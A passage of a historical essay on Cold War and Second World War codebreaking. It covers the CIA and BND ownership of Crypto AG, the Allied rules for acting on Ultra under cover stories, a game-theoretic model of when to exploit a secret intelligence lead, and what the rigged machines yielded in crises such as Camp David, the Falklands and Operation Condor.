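Turkey planned to order more Aroflex machines from Philips, the Dutch electronics company, than it needed for NATO, and to use the rest for diplomatic messages. Philips, the NSA and the Dutch intelligence service worked together to supply a special version that looked like a genuine Aroflex but contained a modified form of the weaker civilian design.

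The main failure was with Gretag, a Swiss competitor whose founder, Edgar Gretener, would not cooperate and whose later owner, Ciba-Geigy, would not sell. One BND officer called the firm the biggest danger to the operation, because it made secure machines for the same customers. Crypto AG cut its prices to keep those customers, and there were smear campaigns against Gretag's equipment. The American telephone company AT&T bought Gretag in 1991 under pressure from the CIA, which wanted access to the machines that protected messages between banks. Gretag had just sold that business to another Swiss firm, Omnisec, without knowing that the CIA also owned Omnisec.

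Crypto Museum lists three companies that the agencies owned, fourteen that they controlled, and only two that they did not control, Gretag and the Australian firm RanData. But "controlled" may cover very different arrangements. One of the fourteen, the Austrian firm Mils, sold mostly one-time-pad systems, and it is unclear what the agencies could have done to those.

### How far to trust the leaked histories

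Historians can check the 1950s part of this story against Friedman's letters and reports, which the NSA released in censored form. The account of later years depends heavily on the leaked CIA and BND histories. The CIA's historical centre completed its 96-page text in 2004, and German intelligence officials compiled an oral history in 2008.

Veterans of the operation, some of them proud of what they had achieved, decided to record it after meeting in Berlin in 1999. The CIA text summarizes a longer classified study and was written to send to the BND. German officers who thought it inaccurate produced their own version. Dover and Aldrich find the agreement between the two accounts compelling because each side was writing against the other. That is a good argument for the main events, since either side would have been glad to correct the other about who bought the company and who designed the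 ciphers. It is much weaker for claims about the operation's value, because both sides wanted it to look like a triumph.

The accounts disagree most clearly about what happened after the Germans left. According to the CIA, it kept sharing intelligence from the operation. A BND officer said that the Americans changed some of the ciphers so that the Germans could no longer read them. The accounts also contain plain mistakes, such as the CIA's statement that Jenks died in 1979, when in fact he left the NSA that year and lived another ten. Peter Frutiger, a former head of research whom the CIA considered disloyal, said in 2020 that he had knowingly worked with the agency, though both he and the CIA had reputations to protect.

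### Was it worth owning the company?

Instead of buying Crypto AG, the Americans could have relied on cryptanalysis alone. Crypto Museum gives figures for how much intercepted traffic the NSA could read around 1980:

| Machines | Share read |
|---|---|
| Older mechanical Hagelin models | 82% |
| CX-52 | 50% |
| Electronic models with American or German designs | 96% |
| New Gretag machines | 7% |

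Cryptanalysis worked well against old machines but was failing against good new ones. The gap between 96 and 7 per cent exaggerates the benefit of owning Crypto AG, however, because without it some customers would have bought other weak machines. A better guide is an estimate that the NSA read about 57 per cent of the enciphered messages it intercepted in 1977 and would have read at most 29 per cent without Crypto AG. But the estimate comes from people who had reason to make the operation look good.

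The Americans could also have kept Hagelin as a friendly supplier, which was cheap and had already produced the H-460. But he had sold 347 secure machines to forbidden countries when the NSA broke its promises to him, and nobody could be sure what his successor would do. By 1969 the practical choice was between buying the company and letting the Germans own it, perhaps with the French. Ownership was useful mainly for keeping an arrangement the CIA already had.

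The purchase soon paid for itself. Around 1980 Crypto AG had a cash reserve of about $20 million, and the BND used much of its share of the profits for other operations. But the firm had its first year without a profit in 1987, and by the early 1990s it needed new capital. The BND withdrew because it feared both exposure and the expense, and the CIA bought its shares for $17.1 million.

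## Acting on Ultra without revealing it

Acting on an intercepted message is riskier than reading it. Reading leaves no trace, so the owners of Crypto AG could do it for years without alarming their customers. The Allies faced this risk throughout the war because they used Ultra to sink ships and bomb fuel dumps, and every loss gave the Germans a reason to ask how the Allies had known where to look.

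The Allies let very few people see the decrypts and required them to hide the source whenever they acted on one.

### Who could see the decrypts

Early in the war the British passed off their best decrypts as reports from secret agents. John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, described the results for *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a secret postwar study for USCIB, the board that supervised American signals intelligence. Some readers knew the truth and used the reports properly. Others guessed it and sometimes used the reports carelessly, and the codebreakers had no control over people who officially knew nothing. The rest assumed the reports came from "untrustworthy scoundrels" and threw them away. The British had dropped this disguise by the end of 1943, apparently for political reasons.

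Before Pearl Harbor, Washington kept its Japanese decrypts from many of the officials who needed them. The congressional inquiry concluded that the people in charge had cared more about hiding that they had broken the code than about using the intelligence they got from it. Sharing decrypts is difficult because readers need to know a report's source to judge how far to trust it, but everyone who knows the source can give the secret away.

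By 1944 the British and Americans had settled on common rules. The War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), which covered the Pacific and Asia, normally limited Ultra to headquarters at army level or above. At an army headquarters, the commander, the chief of staff, their deputies, and the heads of intelligence and operations were eligible. A commander who wanted to add anyone else had to apply to Washington or London. Each reader signed a form saying he understood the rules, and he lost access when he left his post. His superiors were supposed to avoid sending him anywhere the enemy might capture him.

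### Special Liaison Units

Special Liaison Units were small teams of radio operators and cipher clerks who delivered Ultra from Bletchley Park to commanders in the field. They had their own ciphers and took their orders on Ultra from London, so a general could not tell his unit to relax the rules. Raymond Miller writes that the British intended the units to stop commanders from using Ultra carelessly or ambitiously.

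A study of American commands in Europe, now among the NSA's records, describes a typical day. The unit deciphered incoming messages and delivered them four times a day, or immediately if urgent. An American officer called the Ultra representative signed for each one. He kept his maps in a guarded tent or van and briefed the authorised officers for 15 to 30 minutes every morning. He then destroyed the messages or returned them to the unit for destruction. The 28 men who held this job were mostly lawyers in civilian life. Some had false titles, such as "Russian Liaison", to satisfy curious colleagues.

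These precautions slowed Ultra down. Army headquarters had to receive it encrypted with one-time pads, a rule that began in North Africa, where the Germans might have overrun a headquarters and captured a cipher machine. A unit with a machine could handle at least three times as many messages as one with pads, and with fewer errors. The rule stayed in force in western Europe, where the danger had mostly passed, so the armies had a slower system than the larger headquarters behind them, even though they often needed the information sooner.

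### What commanders could not do

A commander could attack a specific target he knew about from Ultra only if he had arranged a plausible alternative source, normally a reconnaissance flight. His orders to units that did not know about Ultra could not include the exact time or place of an enemy operation, or the name of a ship that only Ultra had revealed. Pilots could be told only what reconnaissance might have discovered, because they might be shot down and questioned. The War Department told commanders that "momentary tactical advantage is not sufficient ground for taking any risk" of exposing the source.

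An Allied attack on German trucks near Marburg helps explain the rules. Early one morning, a decrypt placed a large number of the trucks in some woods. The air commander's staff sent a pilot to look at an area that included the woods, and he reported a huge concentration of vehicles. Fighter-bombers then attacked, and by the end of the day their crews claimed more than 400. Neither the reconnaissance pilot nor the bomber crews needed to know about the decrypt. If captured, any of them could have explained the attack truthfully without mentioning Ultra.

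Besides reconnaissance, the Allies used attacks on extra targets as cover. In March 1945 a decrypt showed that two factories were making all the medium howitzer ammunition for the German armies in the west. The Allies had never bombed either factory. They destroyed both within hours and bombed at least two similar factories nearby to make their choice of targets look less well informed.

Prisoners could also provide cover. During the Normandy campaign, a captured German pilot said that his unit flew from Essay. A local intelligence officer had heard only of an airfield at Lessay and recommended bombing it. The Ultra representative knew from decrypts that the Germans had ploughed up Lessay and were using Essay and nearby Lonrai. He couldn't reveal this, but the prisoner's statement was a good reason to photograph the area. The photographs showed both airfields and a third that had not appeared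 in Ultra, and the Allies attacked all three the next day.

Ultra often worked in this indirect way. Representatives consulted for the NSA study said it was more valuable for identifying which reports from other sources were correct than for supplying targets. An officer who had read the decrypts could publish the right conclusion as a good guess from radio traffic or photographs, and delete a wrong one before it reached the troops. This also made Ultra easy to conceal, because the other evidence was genuine.

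The rules depended heavily on self-control. Representatives could check written summaries, but not every order or conversation. They found the temptation for a commander to misuse Ultra "well-nigh irresistible at times", and daily reminders did not entirely remove it. USCIB nevertheless judged that the later rules protected the source and still allowed the fullest possible use. The people who made that judgement had run the system and already knew that the secret had survived.

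The rules also loosened when the Allies were winning. Once their air forces were bombing villages behind the German lines every day, they could add a village where Ultra had located a division to the next list of targets without revealing to the Germans that they knew the division was there.

### Convoys to North Africa

The Axis armies in Libya depended on ships from Italy, and decrypts often gave the British the ships' routes and timetables. On 7 November 1941 a convoy of seven merchant ships left Naples. Decrypts had alerted the British to it, and a reconnaissance aircraft found it the next afternoon. A squadron of cruisers and destroyers then sailed from Malta and sank all seven merchant ships that night.

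The International Churchill Society (2013) describes an exchange about such an attack that month. Churchill worried that a naval signal from Malta had given too much detail about a convoy. Stewart Menzies, the head of Britain's secret intelligence service, assured him that the signal relied on an aircraft sighting, which "quite naturally corresponded with our Most Secret information".

Menzies was right about the signal, but the aircraft was there because of the decrypts. An enemy who accepted each sighting as genuine could still have wondered why British pilots were so lucky. If a routine patrol had a one in five chance of finding a given convoy (an invented figure), patrols would find five convoys in a row by luck only about once in 3,000 times. Sending patrols over empty sea as well helps to hide this pattern, because the enemy also sees many aircraft that find nothing. But these extra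 flights use up fuel and crews, and the pilots may never learn why they are making them.

Bad weather could make a sighting impossible. Winterbotham claimed that after an attack in such weather, he sent a message congratulating an imaginary agent in Naples, in a cipher the Germans could read. The story is a good example of cover, but his memoir is unreliable, so it may not have happened as he told it.

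In the Atlantic, the US Navy gave its commanders at sea estimates of U-boat positions and said the estimates came from direction-finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings on it from several places. The German navy investigated its ciphers more than once, though it kept using them, so USCIB goes too far in claiming that the Germans never suspected codebreaking and blamed new detection equipment.

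### Cape Matapan

In March 1941 Bletchley Park read Italian naval messages showing that the Italian fleet planned a major operation for the 28th. The messages did not make the operation's purpose clear, but Admiral Andrew Cunningham, who commanded the British Mediterranean Fleet at Alexandria, thought the Italians would probably attack the convoys carrying British troops to Greece.

If Cunningham had cleared the sea of convoys and sailed, the Italians might have turned back and begun to suspect their ciphers. So he let one convoy keep heading for Greece until dark and then had it turn round. Around midday on the 27th a British flying boat reported three Italian cruisers, which gave him a genuine reason to sail. The Italians intercepted the report, so they had an explanation for what the British did next.

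Cunningham also knew that the Japanese consul in Alexandria watched the fleet. In his memoirs he described going ashore that afternoon to play golf, carrying a suitcase to suggest he would be away overnight. He slipped back on board after dark, and the fleet left. On the night of 28 March it surprised the Italians off Cape Matapan in southern Greece and sank three heavy cruisers and two destroyers. About 2,300 Italians died, and the British lost one aircraft and its crew.

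Cunningham took a moderate risk for a large gain. The sighting made the fleet's departure look like an ordinary response, and the golf trip was mainly meant to hide that departure until it was too late for the Italians to withdraw. Very few people had to lie to support the cover story.

### The killing of Yamamoto

On 14 April 1943 American codebreakers read a message giving the travel plans of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's main fleet. He would fly from Rabaul to an airfield near Bougainville on the 18th in a bomber escorted by six fighters, and the message gave his departure and arrival times. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, asked his intelligence officer whether Japan had anyone as good to replace Yamamoto. The officer didn't think so, and Nimitz approved an attack.

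Sixteen American fighters from Guadalcanal took a roundabout route of several hundred miles and met Yamamoto's flight almost exactly when they expected it. They shot down both bombers carrying him and his staff, and Yamamoto was among the dead. The Americans lost one pilot.

The cover story was that coastwatchers, Allied observers hidden in Japanese-held territory, had seen Yamamoto board his aircraft. The story was weak because the fighters had taken off more than half an hour before he did. The Japanese did not know that, but they could have worked out that aircraft from Guadalcanal would have needed to leave very early. The secret also spread among Americans on the island. A war correspondent pieced it together, and military censors had to stop him from publishing.

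The operation would have been hard to reconcile with the rules the War Department issued the following year, because the attack only made sense if the pilots knew the exact time and place. To kill one admiral, Nimitz risked the source that had helped him win the Battle of Midway the year before.

The Americans kept reading Japanese naval messages after they shot down Yamamoto's plane, but that doesn't prove the risk was small. Even with a one-in-three chance that the Japanese would change their codes, the most likely result was that they wouldn't. Whether Nimitz was right depends on how much Yamamoto mattered to the Japanese navy, and the war had already turned against Japan by then.

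### Did Churchill sacrifice Coventry?

On the night of 14 November 1940 German bombers destroyed much of central Coventry and killed more than 500 people. In *The Ultra Secret*, Winterbotham wrote that a decrypt had named the city that afternoon and that Churchill chose not to evacuate it because doing so might have exposed Ultra. Other popular books of the 1970s repeated the story.

Historians reject the story that Churchill let Coventry be bombed to protect Ultra, because he did not know the target. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley Park veteran, reached this conclusion in his official history of British intelligence after examining the records. By 11 November the codebreakers had read about a large moonlight raid called Moonlight Sonata, but the Germans used code words for their targets. A captured airman had spoken of an attack on Coventry and Birmingham. British air intelligence still thought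 London or the south-east was more likely, and the Air Staff told Churchill so on 14 November, though it did not rule out the Midlands.

Churchill's movements also suggest that he did not know the bombers were going to Coventry. That afternoon he was leaving for the country when he read the latest intelligence. He turned back to London because he expected the raid there, and he spent part of the evening on the Air Ministry roof waiting for it.

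The air force also tried to stop the raid by bombing German airfields, sending up night fighters and jamming the radio beams that guided the bombers. R. V. Jones, the scientist who led the work against the beams, later explained that the jammers were set wrongly. Historians still disagree about what time that afternoon the British worked out that the beams crossed over Coventry, and whether they could have warned the city better. But the British found the beams with radio receivers, and the Germans already knew that the British were jamming such beams. The Germans could have attributed a warning based on the beams to those receivers, so the British did not have to choose between protecting Coventry and protecting Ultra.

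### A model of when to use a secret lead

Every user of Ultra had to weigh the gain from acting on it now against the possible loss of later gains. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) present a simple model of this choice in *Timing of cyber conflict*. Their model describes a government with a way into a rival's computers, but the reasoning applies equally well to a broken cipher.

In each period, say a year, the holder sees how much is at stake. It doesn't know the stakes in future years, only how likely the various levels are. It picks a threshold and uses the lead whenever the stakes are at least that high. The model needs five quantities:

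- *q* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold.
- *G* is the average gain when they do.
- *S* is stealth, the chance that the lead still works next year if the holder uses it now.
- *P* is persistence, the chance that it still works next year if the holder doesn't use it.
- *w* is the discount, the value now of one unit of gain next year.

Let *V* be the total value of the lead. With probability *q* the holder uses it, gains *G*, and has a chance *S* of still having a lead worth *V* next year. Otherwise it waits and has a chance *P* of still having it. So

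V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV.

Moving the terms with *V* to one side and dividing gives

V = qG / (1 − w[qS + (1 − q)P]).

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, *w* is 0.9 and *P* is 0.95. Without a cover story, stealth is 0.5, so each year of use has an even chance of ending the lead. If the holder acts only when the stakes are 3 or more, *q* is 4/6 and *G* is 4.5, so the value is 3 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.65), or about 7.2. Now suppose a good cover story raises stealth to 0.9. The table gives the value for every threshold.

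| Use the lead when stakes are at least | Value with stealth 0.5 | Value with stealth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 18.3 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 14.9 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 6.6 |

Cover raises the best possible value from 7.2 to 18.4 and lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1. A holder without cover should therefore ignore the smaller opportunities, but good cover makes it best to use the lead every time. The exact thresholds matter less than this change, since neighbouring rows often have almost equal values.

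The formula leaves out the gains that cover can lose, such as when a target escapes while a commander waits for a reconnaissance aircraft. But in this example the cover story would still be worthwhile if it reduced every gain by as much as 60 per cent, because 40 per cent of 18.4 is slightly more than 7.2.

The results also depend on how the stakes vary. If they can be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, a few occasions matter far more than the rest. The holder should then wait for stakes of at least 16 without cover, or at least 4 with it, so even a well-hidden lead should not be used when the stakes are low.

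Unlike stealth, persistence is a reason to wait. A lead that will probably disappear anyway is not worth saving. With the original stakes and stealth of 0.5, reducing persistence from 0.95 to 0.6 means the lead should be used every time. Axelrod and Iliev use this to explain the attack with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Stuxnet relied on four zero-day vulnerabilities, any of which someone might have patched, so its makers had good reason to use it quickly. The worm also hid its effects well and went unnoticed for 17 months. But Axelrod and Iliev estimated its stealth and persistence after the attack, so the case illustrates their model more than it tests it.

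### Did the Allies use Ultra sparingly?

The Allies let few people read Ultra, but they acted on it under cover far more often than its reputation as a sparingly used secret suggests. By the last year of the war, commanders in Europe were hearing Ultra every morning and using it to choose targets, move divisions and correct other intelligence.

Under the model, this seems sensible. The Germans could have changed their machines at any time for reasons unrelated to Ultra, so unused intelligence might have lost its value. Most decrypts also concerned events that would soon be over, and knowing a convoy's route is useless once the convoy has reached port. The Allies had good cover for many of their actions, because they were already flying patrols, questioning prisoners and bombing targets for other reasons.

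But the model treats a whole year's use as a single event, while the Allies used Ultra constantly. If they acted on it 100 times in a year, they would have a 90 per cent chance of keeping the secret only if each action had at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it. With 1,000 actions, the limit would be about one in ten thousand. This assumes the risks are independent, which is too generous, because an enemy who has noticed several suspicious losses will look harder at the next one. Frequent use therefore required much better cover for each action than a single attack like the one on Yamamoto did.

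The Allies did sometimes leave targets alone to protect Ultra. In June 1941, after sinking the battleship *Bismarck*, the British learned from decrypts where a group of German supply ships was waiting in the Atlantic. The Admiralty decided to spare two of them, the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*, because losing the whole group at once might have made the Germans suspicious. British warships whose crews were unaware of the decision came across both ships by chance, and the Germans lost them too.

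## What Crypto AG yielded in international crises

The evidence about how much Crypto AG let the NSA read is much better than the evidence about what difference the intelligence made. Historians can compare an Ultra decrypt with the battle that followed and ask what the commander did with it. They can't yet do this for Crypto AG because, as Kornbluh complained in 2020, the American government still keeps the decrypts secret. The leaked CIA and BND histories describe the intelligence only in broad terms and rarely explain how anyone used it. Dover and Aldrich add that busy leaders seldom write down which report changed their minds.

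### How much the NSA read

People who call the operation a success quote several percentages that measure different things. The table adds two figures to those already given for the 1970s, both from *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the Daily Herald's reprint of Greg Miller's *Washington Post* article.

| Figure | What it is a share of | Period |
|---|---|---|
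| 57% (at most 29% without Crypto AG) | Enciphered messages that the NSA intercepted | 1977 |
| 96% (7% for new Gretag machines) | Intercepted messages from electronic machines with American or German designs | About 1980 |
| About 40% | Foreign-government messages that the NSA decoded | At times in the 1980s |
| More than half | Intelligence gathered by the NSA's G group | Early 1980s |

The first two rows are success rates, while the last two show how much of the NSA's output came from Crypto AG machines. A government whose ciphers the NSA could not break would lower a success rate but would not affect the 40 per cent, which counts only decoded messages. So the NSA could get 40 per cent of its decrypts from Crypto AG and still know little of what Moscow and Beijing, which never bought the machines, were saying in private. G group covered almost everywhere except the Soviet Union and Asia,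 which had their own groups. The Americans did learn something about both powers by reading what other governments wrote about dealing with them.

The percentages don't measure importance, since a telegram about a lost passport counts as much as an order to attack. Sales are an even worse guide to intelligence value. Nigeria bought a large shipment of machines, but two years later the agencies had still received no intelligence from them. A company representative went to investigate and found the machines in a warehouse, in their original packaging.

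### Camp David, 1978

In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter brought Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David to negotiate peace. According to the Daily Herald reprint, the NSA was secretly monitoring Sadat's communications with Cairo. Dover and Aldrich instead describe messages between Egypt and its Arab allies, which they say the Americans read in real time. Both accounts may be true. Sadat's messages to Cairo might have shown Carter which concessions Sadat was preparing his own government to accept, while the messages with Arab allies might have shown how much Arab opposition he expected.

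Dover and Aldrich write that Carter learned from the decrypts what he could achieve and where he could obtain concessions. This is plausible, but they don't identify a concession that he won this way. Carter spent thirteen days negotiating with both leaders, and he might have reached an agreement without the decrypts. The published accounts mention only Egyptian traffic, so the decrypts would have helped him only in dealing with the Egyptians.

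The Egyptians were already suspicious of their machines. They had started their own cipher work with university mathematicians in 1975 and found a weakness in the H-460 by 1976. Crypto Museum reports that they were complaining about another Crypto AG device in the autumn of 1978. A government can evidently doubt its cipher machines for years and still send important messages on them.

### The hostages in Tehran

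In November 1979 Iranian militants stormed the American embassy in Tehran and held 52 Americans for more than a year. Bobby Ray Inman, then director of the NSA, recalled that Carter regularly telephoned to ask how Ayatollah Khomeini's government was reacting to the latest American messages. Inman said he could answer about 85 per cent of the time. Algeria, which carried messages between the two governments, also used Crypto AG machines, so the NSA could read Algerian traffic too.

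Inman's figure is his recollection, some forty years later, of how often he had an answer for the president. It does not measure what share of Iranian messages the NSA read or how often the answers were right. But Carter kept calling, which suggests he found the answers useful.

The decrypts did not free the hostages quickly. Eight American servicemen died in a failed rescue attempt in April 1980, and Iran released the hostages on 20 January 1981, just after Carter left office. Carter could learn from Iranian messages how Tehran had reacted to an offer, but he still needed Tehran to accept one. Iran's decision-makers could also talk face to face, so their arguments with one another may never have gone through a cipher machine. The decrypts may have helped more in the final bargaining through Algeria, though no published document shows that Carter won any particular term because of them.

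Intercepted Libyan messages from those years had consequences that are easier to trace. They indicated that Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was paying the president's brother, Billy Carter. Inman passed this to the Justice Department, and the FBI investigated. Billy Carter falsely denied taking payments, but he avoided prosecution and agreed to register as a foreign agent.

Crypto AG's role is less certain. Miller lists Libya among the firm's leading customers in 1981. But Jacobs (2020) reports in *Maximator* that Dutch codebreakers, who shared intercepts with four other European services, never saw Libyan traffic from Crypto AG machines, though they did see it from Gretag machines. The same doubt applies to the Libyan messages that President Reagan cited in 1986 after a bombing in Berlin.

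Jacobs's second example is from 1991, when an Iranian team murdered Shapour Bakhtiar, a former Iranian prime minister living in exile in Paris. A BND document says that Iran enciphered its messages about the killing on Crypto AG machines, but a Dutch source who was closely involved told Jacobs that the Iranians used a hand cipher, which several countries broke. Jacobs suggests that the CIA and BND histories sometimes credit the operation with too much, and that their writers were not close to the codebreaking.

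### The Iran–Iraq war

The NSA also read Iranian messages during the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988. The usual figure is 19,000 messages, but sources disagree about the period it covers. The Daily Herald reprint gives more than 19,000 for the whole war, while Crypto Museum gives 19,000 for 1988 alone. That would be between six and seven messages a day over the whole war, or about 52 a day in 1988.

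Both sources put the readable share of Iranian traffic at 80 to 90 per cent, which implies a total of 21,000 to 24,000 messages. If those covered the whole war, Iran would have sent only about eight enciphered messages a day. That seems very few for a government that was at war and had embassies around the world, so the messages probably date from 1988, unless the total includes only some kinds of message.

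American analysts used the decrypts for reports on Iran's links to terrorists and its attempts to target dissidents. Crypto Museum calls Iran by far the best source of intelligence among the firm's customers. The CIA thought the readable share would have dropped below 10 per cent if Iran had not used the rigged machines. That estimate is close to the 7 per cent for Gretag and makes sense only if Iran would otherwise have found machines as good as Gretag's. Neither source names an attack the Americans prevented or a dissident they warned because of the decrypts.

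### The Falklands

GCHQ was already reading some Argentine naval messages when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation has published a decrypted signal of 28 March, apparently to the submarine *Santa Fé*, about reconnaissance of a beach or a landing. It was among the first solid signs that an invasion was imminent. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, saw it on the evening of 31 March.

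Two days' warning was not enough to reinforce islands 8,000 miles away. But the same evening the head of the navy told Thatcher that he could assemble a task force, and she told him to prepare it. This is a rare case where we can see a decision follow a decrypt. The published description doesn't identify the cipher, so the message may have had nothing to do with Crypto AG.

The Argentine navy and diplomatic service used two Crypto AG models, the HC-550 and HC-570, which shared a rigged cipher. The army bought many of its machines from the Israeli government, so Crypto AG's weaknesses exposed only part of Argentina's traffic. There are several accounts of how Britain came to read that part:

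- According to the CIA history, the United States passed intelligence to Britain. It gives no details.
- A BND officer wrote in 2009 that the British had "of course" got the method of solution from the Americans.
- A Dutch source who took part told Jacobs that GCHQ could not read the Crypto AG traffic and asked European services for help. A specialist from the Dutch navy's codebreaking centre travelled to GCHQ and explained how the machines worked. GCHQ then found its own solution. The Dutch had learned the design from the BND through the Maximator alliance of European codebreakers.
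- Otto Leiberich, who headed West Germany's central cipher office, recalled that his office had passed on what it knew about the Argentine codes, according to ScienceBlogs' *The Role of Cryptology in the Falklands War*.

Most of this is consistent if the Americans supplied decrypted messages while the Europeans explained how to decrypt them. Jacobs thinks that GCHQ may have asked both groups of allies and that the Dutch answered first, perhaps because Washington hesitated to take sides in the early weeks. Crypto Museum says that the NSA refused to help and cites Jacobs, but he doesn't claim this.

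The accounts disagree mainly about who supplied the method. The Dutch account is stronger on this point because it comes from someone directly involved, while the BND officer seems to have thought the answer too obvious to need evidence. But the Dutch account rests on one unnamed person, and it leaves unclear why GCHQ still needed help in 1982. The Americans had been telling GCHQ about the operation since at least 1973, and Dover and Aldrich write that by the early 1980s GCHQ was getting much of its intelligence on the developing world from Crypto AG machines. Jacobs's best explanation is that GCHQ had neglected Argentina.

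All three countries' agencies claim that the codebreaking mattered enormously. The CIA history calls reading Argentine messages critical to Britain's success, and the BND history suggests that the operation may have decided the war. According to Coast FM's *Falklands War would have been lost without GCHQ* (2020), GCHQ's authorised history claims that Britain would have lost without the agency. These claims are not independent, because each agency was describing its own work or that of its partners. The British claim also covers everything GCHQ did, including its work on any traffic not encrypted on Crypto AG machines.

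Argentine forces still sank six British ships and a landing craft (MercoPress, 2020). A pilot can attack within hours of receiving an order, so even a cipher that codebreakers solve every day may give no useful warning. The codebreaking also became harder during the war because the Argentines discovered that someone was reading their messages, perhaps from a remark in Parliament by Ted Rowlands, a former minister. They couldn't replace their machines quickly, so they began changing the key every hour instead of every three days. Each key then covered on average 1/72 as much text, and an hour's messages might not be enough to break it.

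GCHQ was still intercepting useful traffic at the end of the war. On 13 June it picked up Argentine air force conversations from the islands. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* files, these indicated that resistance could last only another 24 to 48 hours. The Argentines surrendered the next day. By then the British were already close to the islands' capital and winning, so the intercept probably confirmed their plans more than it changed them.

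### Noriega in the Vatican embassy

The United States invaded Panama on 20 December 1989 to seize its ruler, Manuel Noriega. He evaded capture and took refuge in the Vatican's embassy on 24 December. The embassy reported this to Rome on a Crypto AG machine, and the NSA read the message. According to the CIA history, the message revealed where he was.

The message could have given the Americans only a short lead, because newspapers were reporting Noriega's whereabouts by the next morning. They still couldn't arrest him, because soldiers could not enter the Vatican's embassy without its permission. They surrounded the building and played loud rock music at it, and he gave himself up on 3 January. The NSA's ability to read the Vatican's side of the negotiations could have been more useful than finding out where he was hiding, but the published accounts don't discuss it.

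### What the agencies knew about killings in South America

Argentina's military government killed thousands of its opponents between 1976 and 1983. Dover and Aldrich write that more than 30,000 people fell victim to its persecution. The navy, a Crypto AG customer, led much of the repression. Argentina also joined Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay in Operation Condor, a secret campaign to find and kill opponents of their governments, including exiles in Europe and the United States.

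The Condor countries built their communications network with Crypto AG machines. They began with CX-52s, and in 1977 Argentina supplied a newer electronic model, the H-4605, according to Miller and Mueller (2020), in *Thailand among countries targeted in CIA-Crypto espionage*. The H-4605 was a modified version of the H-460, one of those that Crypto Museum says the NSA could still read by using more computing power. The NSA could therefore follow at least part of the campaign, and according to Miller's article, the agencies did track it. But without the decrypts, outsiders can't tell how soon the NSA read a given message, or whether any message named a victim who could still have been saved.

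This uncertainty matters most in the murder of Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador. On 21 September 1976 a car bomb in Washington killed him and a colleague, Ronni Moffitt. The Condor network was still using CX-52s, and even around 1980 the NSA could read only about half the traffic from that model, so it may have missed any messages about the plot. Kornbluh also reports that the NSA resisted FBI and Justice Department requests for help with the murder investigation. More than a year after the bombing, the prosecutor was still complaining that another agency might be withholding relevant information. The NSA had a reason to be reluctant, since evidence in a trial could have exposed how it got its intelligence, but its secrecy may have protected the murderers.

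American officials knew about Condor. A 1976 CIA memo mentions instructions to ambassadors to express serious concern about its alleged assassination plans. According to Miller and Mueller, the memo shows more concern about killings abroad than about the far larger number inside South America, and the CIA was largely worried about political damage to itself. The same year, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told Argentina's foreign minister that he wanted the Argentine government to succeed and urged it to act quickly. Miller and Mueller found no substantial American effort to expose or stop the killings in the documents they examined.

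A former senior CIA official defended this record to Miller and Mueller by comparing it with the Second World War, when the Allies sometimes let attacks go ahead to protect their codebreaking. He argued that intelligence officers should collect information and leave the response to policymakers. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch replied that knowledge of atrocities always creates a moral obligation, and in extreme cases a legal one.

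The wartime comparison is weak. The Allies constantly acted on Ultra by finding another source that the enemy could believe they had used. Such sources were easy to find in South America, where survivors, exiles and victims' families were openly describing the killings. Washington had also already told its ambassadors to raise Condor, so it evidently thought this wouldn't expose Crypto AG. Protecting a source might explain why officials kept quiet about a particular decrypt, but not why Kissinger encouraged the Argentine government.

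## Sharing the secret with allies

In every account of the Falklands War, Britain needed an ally's help with Argentina's Crypto AG machines. Allies can supply money, machines, skilled people and intercepts from places the holder of a secret lead can't reach. But every government that learns the secret has its own clerks, politicians and ciphers, and the secret may leak through any of them. An ally may also be one of the holder's targets.

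A small extension of Axelrod and Iliev's model shows how much an ally has to contribute. Let *R* be the chance that the lead survives a year if the holder tells nobody, *L* the chance that the ally gives it away in that year, and *w* the discount, as before. A lead that yields *g* a year is worth g / (1 − wR). Sharing lowers the chance of survival to R(1 − L), so it pays only if it raises the yearly gain by a proportion greater than

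wRL / (1 − wR).

Suppose *w* is 0.9 and the ally has a 5 per cent chance of leaking each year. If the lead has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, sharing is worthwhile only if the ally adds more than 21 per cent to the gain. If the lead's chance of surviving is 65 per cent, 7 per cent is enough. A holder who is about to lose the lead anyway risks almost nothing by sharing it, and Poland was close to that position in 1939.

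### The Polish handover

Polish, French and British codebreakers first met in January 1939. The meeting ended in stalemate, according to the BBC's *Poland's overlooked Enigma codebreakers*, because neither the Poles nor the British would reveal what they knew. The Poles had been reading Enigma for six years, but two new rotors had just cut them off from most of the traffic.

By the summer Germany had taken over Czechoslovakia, its troops were gathering on the Polish border, and Britain had promised to defend Poland. On 30 June the head of the Polish signals bureau told his French counterpart that there was "a new development". The Foreign Office Historians' *What's the context?* (2019) explains that he meant the Poles were now willing to talk, since they had made no technical breakthrough. The Science Museum's *Breaking Enigma* adds that they knew further progress would take money and foreign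 help.

On 25 and 26 July, in the Pyry Forest south of Warsaw, the Poles showed their visitors everything they had: the rotor wiring, working replicas of the machine, the bomba, and a method using perforated sheets devised by Rejewski's colleague Henryk Zygalski. Like the bomba, the sheets relied on messages in which a repeated letter came out the same both times. Whatever the plugboard setting, only about 40 per cent of rotor positions can produce such a repeat, and each sheet had holes at those positions. The codebreaker stacked one sheet for each such message, shifting each sheet to allow for that message's starting point. Light came through only where every sheet had a hole. With ten messages, light would come through by chance at about two of the 17,576 positions for each rotor order.

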